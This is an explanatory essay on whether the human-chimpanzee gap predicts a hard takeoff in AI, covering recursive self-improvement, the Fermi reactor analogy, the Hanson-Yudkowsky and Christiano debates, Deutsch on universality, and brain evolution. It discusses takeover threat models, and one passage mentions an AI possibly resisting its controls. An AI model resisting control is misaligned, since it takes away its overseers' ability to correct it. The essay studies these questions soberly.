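# The human threshold of general intelligence, and whether human evolution predicts a hard takeoff in AI

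## The human case and how it entered the debate about AI

Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives, but only humans have built a technological civilisation. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI), above all the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, treat this history as evidence about what machines will do. They suspect that general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including new ones, has a threshold at which a small further increase has a large effect. They think human ancestors crossed this threshold recently, and that AI systems could cross a similar one and then improve very fast. Critics such as the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubt that the human case applies to AI.

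### From the last common ancestor to industry

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, a comparison of full ape DNA sequences, dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an earlier date, about 7 million years ago, for the oldest fossil anyone has assigned to the human lineage, a skull from Chad, but treats the assignment as unproven. The skull held a brain slightly smaller than a chimpanzee's. *Australopithecus*, a genus of African apes that walked upright, appears after about 4.2 million years ago. *Homo erectus* appeared in Africa about two million years ago and spread into much of Asia, according to the Natural History Museum's *Homo erectus our ancient ancestor*.

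The age of *Homo sapiens* depends on what one counts. The oldest fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old according to Smithsonian magazine's *An Evolutionary Timeline of Homo Sapiens*, while the Natural History Museum gives the species' age as "perhaps 400,000 years". Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago and industrialisation roughly 250 years ago.

The table takes the split as six million years ago. Its brain volumes are averages from Tattersall and colleagues.

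| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since the split | Average brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | 6 million | 100% | 405 ml (living chimpanzees) |
| *Australopithecus* | 4.2 million | 70% | 446 ml (*A. afarensis*) |
| *Homo erectus* | 2 million | 33% | 959 ml (Java and China) |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 5% | 1,499 ml (Ice Age fossils) |
| Farming | 12,000 | 0.2% | no separate figure |
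| Industry | 250 | 0.004% | 1,330 ml (people today) |

Tattersall and colleagues warn against reading the column of volumes as a steady climb. Brains grew in irregular episodes, and independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. Small-brained australopiths made the first stone tools, and their brains did not grow noticeably afterwards. Within *Homo sapiens*, average brain volume has since fallen by about a tenth, so farming and industry arrived without further brain growth. They also arrived very late. One style of handaxe stayed in use for nearly 1.5 million years before invention sped up.

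Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, though the human brain is a little over three times as large, and a short stretch of evolution separates the two species. Yet humans have split the atom and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees still live in forests and crack nuts with stones. People who draw the analogy with AI argue that if such a small change in the brain made such a large difference in ability, a small improvement in an AI system might make a comparable difference, and that developers can improve AI systems far faster than evolution can improve brains.

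### How developers make an AI system

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of data. A language model is first trained to guess the next fragment of text, and developers then usually train it further on conversations and on problems with checkable answers. Developers don't program the resulting skills by hand, and they only partly understand how the weights produce them. Training a leading model takes months and a great many specialised chips, but the result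 is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and each copy has everything the original learned. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that starting up millions of instances of an AI costs much less than training millions of employees.

### What a hard takeoff would be

A hard takeoff is a rise of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in a time too short for society to respond, such as days to months. Many sources call this a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM". These terms tend to combine three questions that CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats separately: how fast AI improves, whether its progress includes a sudden jump, and whether one project pulls ahead of all the others.

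The speed of a takeoff depends partly on the shape of growth. Under exponential growth each doubling takes as long as the last, so a capability that doubles yearly is eight times as great after three years. CeSIA associates fast takeoff with growth whose rate itself increases. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, so in theory the capability passes any given level before the end of the second year. In practice something would run short first, perhaps chips or electricity, and much of the dispute is about how soon.

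A break is a jump that earlier trends gave no reason to expect, so growth can be very fast and still be smooth. CeSIA describes continuity as a measure of surprise. One possible source of surprise is an overhang, which is a stock of unused resources, such as computing power or recorded knowledge, that a new ability can exploit at once. For example, if the world already has enough computers to run a million copies of a human-level AI when someone first works out how to write one, the jump could be large.

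The human case shows why the speed of a transition and its continuity are separate questions. A long series of intermediate forms, including *Homo erectus*, connected the common ancestor to modern people, so there was no single leap at the scale of generations. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, makes an admittedly forced comparison between AI research since the mid-1950s and the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appear in the fossil record. On that scale, seven million years of human evolution correspond to about one year, so a transition with many intermediate steps could still finish before most governments had passed a law about it.

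*Homo sapiens* is the only human species left; Neanderthals had largely disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. A takeoff in AI might likewise leave one system or company dominant, or several rivals might advance together. A fast takeoff makes the first outcome more likely, though not certain, because a lead of a few months matters more when AI advances a great deal in that time.

### The multiplication factor

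People who expect a hard takeoff usually argue from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research or redesign that makes the next AI better at the same work. Whether this process accelerates or dies out depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago.

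When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces this way. More generally, it is the average number of further steps each step sets off. If k is below 1, the chain dies out, and one starting neutron yields an average total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99. If k is above 1, the sum grows without limit.

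On 2 December 1942 Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod drawn out of the pile a little at a time. At each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as the formula predicts when k is below 1. Then he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It did. With k at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later, enough time for fourteen doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

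With k so close to 1, one doubling takes more than a thousand generations of neutrons. It took as long as two minutes largely because about 0.6% of the neutrons from uranium fission come out late, when fission products decay. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a runaway process therefore depends both on k and on how long each step takes. An AI feedback loop that has to wait for new chip factories is slow even if k is well above 1, whereas one that runs through software changes may be quick.

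Yudkowsky sets out three cases for the return on effort that an AI puts into improving AI.

If k is well below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which millions of artificial geniuses would achieve only slightly more than one. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If an effort w yields an improvement of only log(w), feeding that improvement back in adds almost nothing. For w = 1,000, using natural logarithms, the successive results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915.

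A k slightly above 1 produces an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has behaved this way for many decades, with output growing roughly exponentially as people reinvest what they discover. In this scenario, AI would take over the work piece by piece and growth would gradually speed up, perhaps until world output doubled in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes the general picture to Hanson but adds that Hanson had not confirmed it. The upheaval would be unprecedented, though people would have some chance to react.

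If k is far above 1 and the steps are short, the result is an "intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky also calls a hard takeoff. He argues that if gains in intelligence became exponentially harder to find, human evolution should have taken far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. On the dates in the table, the later passage took about 1.7 million years and the earlier one 2.2 million. He calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and elapsed time is a crude measure of how hard the gains were to find. He also argues that farming, science and computers built on one another while human brains kept the same basic design, because people couldn't use their discoveries to make their neurons faster, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to speed up its own thinking.

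Yudkowsky uses the reactor as a simple process to begin with, not as evidence for an intelligence explosion, and says in a footnote that "no argument by analogy is intended." Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate beforehand that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Nobody understood thinking machines that well when Yudkowsky wrote, and he did not claim to know k for AI. He also notes that the comparison is too reassuring in one way, because a reactor does not resist its controls the way an AI might.

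### The debate from Good to the present

The idea that machine intelligence could drive its own growth is older than the comparison with apes. The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, wrote of an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined putting a sufficiently good machine to work on designing a better one, after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. The better-known version dates from 1965, though the volume containing it is dated 1966. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first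 such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's thesis does not rest on evolution, so it can be true even if the human case is a poor guide.

The human case became a point of contention in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He then described Douglas Engelbart's team, which had come close to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext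 and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should be expected to do better.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains had done better. He asked what separated Engelbart from the cases in which a "world takeover" had succeeded, among which he did not count farming or industry. His answer was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. Hanson did not see why AIs should have more of that advantage than human teams with tools. He granted that some early innovations had left a single winner, since life on Earth shows no trace of any rival form. But he said the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely, mainly because information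 leaked from one group to another. The two therefore disagreed about which past event AI would resemble, and much of the dispute was about whether one project would pull ahead. They debated again in person in 2011.

In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), Yudkowsky tried to move the debate beyond citing rival precedents. He asked people on each side to write down a curve for the returns on investing in intelligence and to say which historical facts would refute it.

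Five years later, Christiano (2018) made a new case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change on record. He considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speeds in blog posts and online chat in late 2021, they returned to this comparison. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises the exchange, reports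 that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, made their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction.

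## The claim that humans are just above the threshold of general intelligence

Some people who expect a hard takeoff also think humans have barely more intelligence than a species needs to build a technological civilisation. If they are right, the human level is not special, and there is no particular reason for progress in AI to stop there. The claim is hard to assess, partly because people use the word "threshold" for three different abilities.

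A mind is past the threshold of universality if it can in principle think anything thinkable. A species is past the threshold of civilisation if it can build technology cumulatively, with each generation adding to what it learned from the one before. A mind is past the threshold of self-sustaining improvement if it can raise its own intelligence and use the gain to raise it again, which requires a multiplication factor k of at least 1 for its work on itself. Humans have clearly passed the threshold of civilisation, so the dispute there is about how far above it they are. People still disagree about whether human thought is universal, and humans have not yet made their own brains better at improving brains.

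### Deutsch's case for universality

The idea of universality comes from computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, following a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other such machine when given the right instructions on the tape. An ordinary computer is universal apart from its limited memory. Given enough time and memory, a slow computer can compute anything a fast one can.

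The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human understanding is universal too. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum thread about the book, quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if human brains lack speed or memory, people can add more, as they have long done with pencil and paper and now do with computers. If no such aid could ever make up for the lack, then part of the world cannot be explained, and Deutsch considers believing this equivalent to believing in the supernatural. He compares accepting a realm that only superhumans can explain to believing in the Greek gods.

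*David Deutsch*, a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, discusses whether another kind of mind could have special hardware for concepts that people lack. In response, Deutsch imagines someone born without the piece of brain that produces mathematical insight. That piece communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. He similarly guesses that an ape with intricate enough changes to its neurons could run a human mind despite its much smaller memory, because people never use all of theirs at once. He adds that the experiment would be highly immoral, since it would put a person inside a deficient brain.

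One of Yudkowsky's own examples gives Deutsch some support. Yudkowsky says humans can grasp concepts that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven. But people can't recognize thirty-seven objects at a glance. They count them, using a rule that leads from each number to the next, and the same rule extends to thirty-seven million without any new insight. Number systems are among Deutsch's main examples of a "jump to universality", in which a small change to a system of limited reach makes its reach unlimited. People also have to learn the rule. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2008 that the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon, whose language has no words for exact numbers, could match a row of objects in front of them but made errors when they had to remember a large quantity. The Pirahã have ordinary human brains, so some apparent limits of the mind are due to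 missing tools, or in Deutsch's terms missing software.

Deutsch expects AI to arrive by a jump of this kind too, from something much less powerful, and he doesn't count better imitation of human conversation as progress towards it. His position is unusual in the takeoff debate because he predicts a sharp threshold but puts humans and AI on the same side of it, with no higher kind of mind beyond. The characters in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) accept a similar idea, the "General Intelligence Theorem", that a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. Egan's future therefore contains human-level minds running on fast computers but no superintelligences.

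### Yudkowsky's immortal mouse

Yudkowsky objects that universality in Turing's sense is far too easy to achieve. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, and some probably never could. If one of them were immortal, never got bored, and had an endless supply of paper tape, they could follow rules to simulate by hand a Turing machine that simulated the mathematician John von Neumann. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person running the simulation still wouldn't. Yudkowsky says an immortal mouse would also be over this threshold, as most complex systems are, but would still get much less out of its thinking than a human does over any period that matters.

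A commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, an essay on AI risk, makes a related point about computers. The threshold for universality is extremely low. A computer with only one type of instruction can be universal, and so is Rule 110, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. This threshold is also the last one, because there is no stronger class of machine. Passing it therefore can't be what separates people from mice.

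According to Yudkowsky, the person with the tape lacks an apt representation, a way of thinking about the problem that makes it workable. He would call a mind truly general if it could quickly create apt representations for almost any solvable problem. If there is such a threshold, he writes, "we are under that threshold, not over it." An AI that could rewrite its own source code to create new forms of thought for each new problem might cross it. For humans he prefers the phrase "significantly more generally applicable intelligence", which fits with treating generality as a matter of degree.

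The mouse example is a good answer to Egan's theorem, which Yudkowsky thinks was inspired by Turing's result, but it is less clearly an answer to Deutsch. As one participant in the forum thread points out, Deutsch treats the universality of computers and the universality of explainers as separate. Deutsch claims that people can create new explanations, and a person who can do that should also be able to create whatever representations those explanations require.

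That claim is hard to reconcile with the differences between people. Patel told Deutsch that 21 to 24% of Americans score in the lowest band of a national literacy survey, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, the obstacle is software. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, and to his own relatives, who quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak once they were forced to emigrate. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as the correlation between one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat twins alike because of some trait nobody has measured.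 This is possible, but the trait would have to affect adoptive parents in separate homes in the same way without researchers noticing it, and Deutsch did not propose one.

Other participants in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* doubt that pencils and computers extend understanding as far as Deutsch needs. One says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could compute a particular value of the Ackermann function that has more digits than the observable universe has atoms, but he still wouldn't understand the result in the sense of fitting it into a picture of the world. Another recalls that in kindergarten he could have carried out every step of Boolean logic with no idea why he was doing it. He agrees that if someone slowly added hardware to his brain until his thoughts ran across both, the enlarged person might come to understand anything, but that person still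 couldn't explain it to him as he is now. He therefore accepts most of what Deutsch says about possible minds, but on his view present-day humans are still as limited as Rees supposed.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another forum essay, goes further and denies that humans are anywhere near general, because they would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated random Turing machine. This is weak evidence about humans in particular, since every possible mind fails at some version of the task. Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

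Yudkowsky concedes that all the future technologies people can currently imagine seem to be within reach of human powers of abstraction, which counts against his view. He doesn't give this much weight, and the sample is biased because it excludes technologies that people can't imagine. For takeoff, whether a mind is universal in principle matters less than what it can do with limited time and memory, and Deutsch agrees that minds can differ in both.

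### The timing argument

The claim is that humans are just above the level of intelligence needed to build a civilisation, and people usually support it with an argument from timing. Suppose the intelligence of human ancestors rose slowly over millions of years until it reached that level. If civilisation followed soon afterwards, genes had little time to change, so the people who built it had about the minimum intelligence required. If a lower level had been enough, some less intelligent ancestor would have built a civilisation earlier.

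A version of this claim was circulating on the forum LessWrong by 2012, when the post *How minimal is our intelligence?* set out to test it. The post credits the writer Gwern with the idea that if civilisation could have begun at a lower IQ, people would now face the same problems with a lower IQ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*). He added that they filled this niche because they got there first, not because they were well adapted to it.

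Genes change slowly compared with history. Yudkowsky uses a standard formula in which a mutation that increases its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. A mutation with a 3% advantage would take about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. At 25 years per generation, that is nearly 22,000 years, longer than the time since farming began. Many mutations can spread at once, and Yudkowsky mentions a claim that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold after farming began. He suspects, though, that much of this change concerned things like digesting milk and wheat. People today probably have much the same inborn ability as the first farmers.

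The premise that civilisation follows soon is weaker. Roughly 288,000 years, or more than 11,000 generations, passed between the oldest known *Homo sapiens* and the first farmers. If the earliest members of the species could already have supported a civilisation, it did not follow soon by any historical standard. The delay is shorter on the scale of human evolution, about 5% of the time since the split from the chimpanzee lineage. If intelligence had risen at a constant rate since that split, the first farmers would have been above the minimum needed for civilisation by about 5% of the total increase. The rise was probably irregular, judging by brain volume, so this figure is only a rough guide to how far above the minimum they might have been.

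### Why farming came so late

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power "arguably" the main factor limiting the pace of civilisation. The timing argument depends on something like this being true, because if something other than intelligence delayed civilisation, the date it began is only weak evidence of how intelligent its founders had to be.

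The anthropologists Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed in 2001 that the ice-age climate had delayed farming. Their paper, *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, compares the last ice age, at the end of the Pleistocene epoch, with the warm period that followed. Ice cores and ocean sediments show that the ice-age climate was dry and changed sharply over short periods. The air also held less carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. Improving a crop takes many generations of people working with the same plants in the same place, and a sudden change of climate could have undone their work. Richerson and his colleagues argue that once the climate settled, farming became possible and, in the long run, compulsory, because groups that got more food from their land outgrew their neighbours.

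The independent origins of farming fit this explanation well. People in the Middle East's Fertile Crescent began growing wheat and barley around the start of the warm period, and people in Mexico domesticated squash and then maize, with no contact between the two. Archaeologists recognise roughly ten or more such origins, most of them within several thousand years of one another. A new gene for intelligence could hardly have appeared in all these populations at about the same time. People in New Guinea also started farming independently, and their ancestors had arrived there some 50,000 years ago. The simplest conclusion is that the common ancestors of all these peoples already had the necessary intelligence, so humans had passed the threshold tens of thousands of years before farming began.

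A supporter of the just-above claim can accept all of this, because even a delay lasting the whole of the last ice age, from about 110,000 to 12,000 years ago, is less than 2% of the time since the split with chimpanzees. *How minimal is our intelligence?* points out that the climate was also warm between about 130,000 and 110,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large, both existed by then. Neither left any sign of farming in those 20,000 years, whereas people started farming within a few thousand years of the last ice age ending. If the earlier climate was just as suitable, something else must have been missing.

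It may have been intelligence. In that case, humans crossed the threshold some time in the past 110,000 years, which strengthens the claim that they are just above it. But it may equally have been a large enough population, or knowledge about plants and tools that took a long time to build up. The LessWrong post instead proposes a gene that appeared about 80,000 years ago and allowed people to make a fatty acid essential for brain growth without eating fish. Until then, according to the post, they could not leave the lakes and rivers of central Africa for the Fertile Crescent. This explanation doesn't fit the fossils, because *Homo sapiens* remains from the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel, next to the Fertile Crescent, are more than 80,000 years old.

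The post is more convincing about what happened after farming began. A city needs food that will keep through bad years, and the Fertile Crescent had an unusually wide choice of grains and long dry seasons that suited them. Storage improved in small steps, from stone-built pits in about 9500 BCE to buildings with raised floors that by 6000 BCE could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years. Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, was a trading village in 4000 BCE and the centre of a city-state a thousand years later. None of these steps seems to have required people to become more intelligent.

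### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, noticed in the 1860s that people in societies without writing or advanced technology had brains as good as those of European scholars. He thought natural selection could have given them brains only a little better than an ape's, since their way of life required no more, so he concluded that some higher intelligence had guided human evolution. Few biologists agreed. The usual reply is that he underestimated what foragers have to do, including tracking animals and dealing with one another, and that abilities that evolved for one purpose often serve another. Yudkowsky finds it amazing that people can program computers with brains adapted to making bows and arrows.

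Wallace's observation matters here even without his conclusion. Natural selection rewarded success at foraging and in forager society, not the ability to run a steel mill. There was therefore no reason for the level of intelligence that selection favoured in foragers to match the level that makes civilisation possible. The timing argument avoids this problem by assuming that intelligence was still rising when it crossed the threshold, but brain volume has fallen since the Ice Age. Yudkowsky notes that this needn't mean intelligence fell, because a more efficient brain can do the same work at a smaller size. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and a large head makes childbirth difficult, so intelligence may have reached a level where the disadvantages of a further increase cancelled out the benefits. If that level was above the threshold, humans could have stayed above it by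 an unknown margin for a long time, until the climate allowed them to use that intelligence.

The timing argument supports a looser claim than Bostrom's sentence suggests. Earlier species of *Homo* lived through several warm periods without farming, which is some evidence that they lacked the ability, and *Homo sapiens* had it for between tens of thousands and about 300,000 years before using it. This puts humans fairly close to the minimum in evolutionary time. But nobody has measured how fast ability was changing, so the timing doesn't show how close humans are to the minimum in ability.

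### Self-sustaining improvement

The argument for a hard takeoff depends mainly on the threshold of self-sustaining improvement. Human evolution provides little direct evidence about that threshold, because human ancestors became more intelligent without redesigning themselves. As Yudkowsky points out, natural selection could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations.

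Yudkowsky doubts that an intelligence explosion must start from anything as capable as Good's ultraintelligent machine, and he tries to bound the threshold from below and above. Natural selection, which has no foresight or understanding, produced human brains, so in principle a very stupid process can create intelligence. It did so through enormous trial and error, involving 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms by an estimate he calls naive. At the other extreme, he imagines an AI with von Neumann's abilities that runs very fast and can work on many problems at once. If this AI couldn't design anything better than itself, human researchers couldn't either, and there would be no intelligence explosion to worry about.

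An optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into efficient machine code, is near the bottom of the range. A programmer can run one on its own code and get a faster compiler, but running the faster version on the same code produces no further improvement. Yudkowsky suggests that mice might likewise do no better than chance at improving mice. His median guess puts the threshold well above the compiler and well below the fast von Neumann, though he says this guess rests mostly on ignorance. When he wrote in 2013, researchers had built many systems that combined intelligence and computing power in new ways, and none had set off an intelligence explosion. He inferred that the next such system had much less than an even chance of doing so, but that the chance of some system doing so over the following decades was much higher.

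The three thresholds also need not come in a fixed order. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might still be unusually good at programming and could perhaps improve itself to the human level. It would then have passed the threshold of self-sustaining improvement before it could have founded a civilisation of its own, whereas humans founded a civilisation first.

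### What a low floor leaves open

The blog post *How intelligent are we?* (Technically Exists, 2018) argues that humans have roughly the minimum intelligence needed for a technological civilisation, and are therefore far less intelligent than is physically possible. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow, because the first species to reach the minimum will tend to be near it whether the maximum is slightly higher or a million times higher.

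Evidence about the upper limit of intelligence has to come from elsewhere. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann achieved far more than an average scientist, though his brain wasn't even twice the average size. He also notes that people do badly at some simple tasks, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers in their heads, and says he knows of no reason why intelligence should suddenly become much harder to improve just beyond the human level. These are reasons to expect that intelligence can exceed the average person's, but they don't show by how much.

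On the other side, Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues that human intelligence is the last great step evolution can take. Drawing on the biologist John Maynard Smith, it claims that language made human-level intelligence possible in a single leap, and that natural selection doesn't act on any further gain. Even if this is correct, it would explain only why evolution stopped, because engineers can make improvements that natural selection doesn't act on. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* asks whether brains made of neurons are approaching a physical limit. Such a limit would come from the properties of living cells, and computer chips have different properties.

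The just-above claim also does not establish how steeply ability rises beyond the threshold. A species slightly more intelligent than humans might achieve vastly more, or most of the benefit might have come from crossing the threshold, with further intelligence adding less and less. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as *Homo sapiens* is already 99% of the way over a threshold, and finds 10% or 0.03% easier to believe, but these numbers are his judgement rather than measurements.

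Even if the threshold is low, skills can still be hard to acquire after a mind has crossed it. Rule 110 can in principle run any program, but finding a useful starting pattern for it takes a great deal of work. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before they farmed, and then almost 12,000 more before they industrialised. Children today are born with the same kind of brain and still need years of teaching before they can do linear algebra, if they ever can. An AI system that crossed a similar threshold could also have a great deal left to learn, and how long that took would depend on how fast it could practise, run experiments and use what people already know.

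## How human and chimpanzee minds differ, and how hard the difference was to evolve

Whether a small step beyond the human level would bring a large gain depends partly on what produced the large gain from chimpanzees to humans. If humans differ mainly in having more neurons, more of the same hardware was enough. If humans have a mental mechanism that chimpanzees lack, evolution had to produce something new. If the main difference is a talent for learning from other people, much of human intelligence belongs to the group rather than to the individual brain. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, write that the matter "remains poorly understood", and each explanation still has defenders.

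### Brains, neurons and genes

A bigger brain is not always more capable. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, based on counts of cell nuclei in samples of dissolved brain tissue. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Humans have far more neurons than elephants do in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which reasoning and language depend.

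| Neurons (billions) | Human | Chimpanzee | Gorilla | African elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 | 28 | 33 | 257 |
| Cerebral cortex | 16 | 6–7 | 9 | 5.6 |

The totals for apes are estimates from the review *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and their cortical figures come from UPI (2016), which reported Herculano-Houzel's work.

Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, argues that these human numbers fit the pattern for primates. A primate brain with twice the mass has about twice the neurons. Rodent brains scale differently, so one as large as a human's would have only about a tenth as many neurons as a human brain. On this view, humans think better than other animals largely because they have the most cortical neurons.

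Neuron numbers can't be the whole explanation, though. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, another review, compares three studies in which people's cortical neuron counts ranged from 10 to 25 billion, from 14.7 to 32 billion and from 7.2 to 14.4 billion. The studies used different methods, but within each, some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. That is close to the ratio between an average human and a chimpanzee, yet the mental differences between ordinary people are nothing like those between the two species. *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain about as large as a chimpanzee's, and archaeologists found stone tools alongside its bones.

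The known genetic differences fit the idea of a scaled-up brain fairly well, because several of them affect how long or how fast the brain grows. Neurons come from progenitor cells, which multiply before they start producing neurons. Each extra round of division doubles the number of progenitors, so getting from 6.5 billion cortical neurons to 16 billion takes only about 1.3 doublings. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on lab-grown brain tissue in which one stage of the progenitors' cycle lasted 17.5 hours in human cells and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee cells.

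Geneticists have also identified particular changes. Humans are the only living apes with a gene called ARHGAP11B, a partial copy of an older gene. In 2020, researchers in Germany and Japan put it into marmoset monkeys, whose fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. In 2015, another team compared the human and chimpanzee versions of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls the activity of a nearby gene. Mouse embryos with the human version grew brains about 12% larger than those with the chimpanzee version. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor to anthropoid brain expansion* proposes a further cause, the number of copies of one repeated stretch of DNA, but this is still a hypothesis. Small genetic changes can evidently enlarge a brain, but it is much less clear how many others it took to make the larger brain think like a human one.

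### Toddlers against apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested how the difference shows in behaviour by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia. The children were two and a half, old enough to talk but too young for reading or arithmetic to have affected their scores. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

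Half of the battery concerned the physical world. Participants had to keep track of a reward while an experimenter moved it, choose the larger of two quantities, or work out from a noise which cup held food. The social half covered learning from a demonstration, communicating with gestures, and "theory of mind", which here meant following someone's gaze and recognising what a person was trying and failing to do.

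| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both halves. The children were ahead on only one. The researchers concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children use these skills to acquire the other abilities that make adults so capable.

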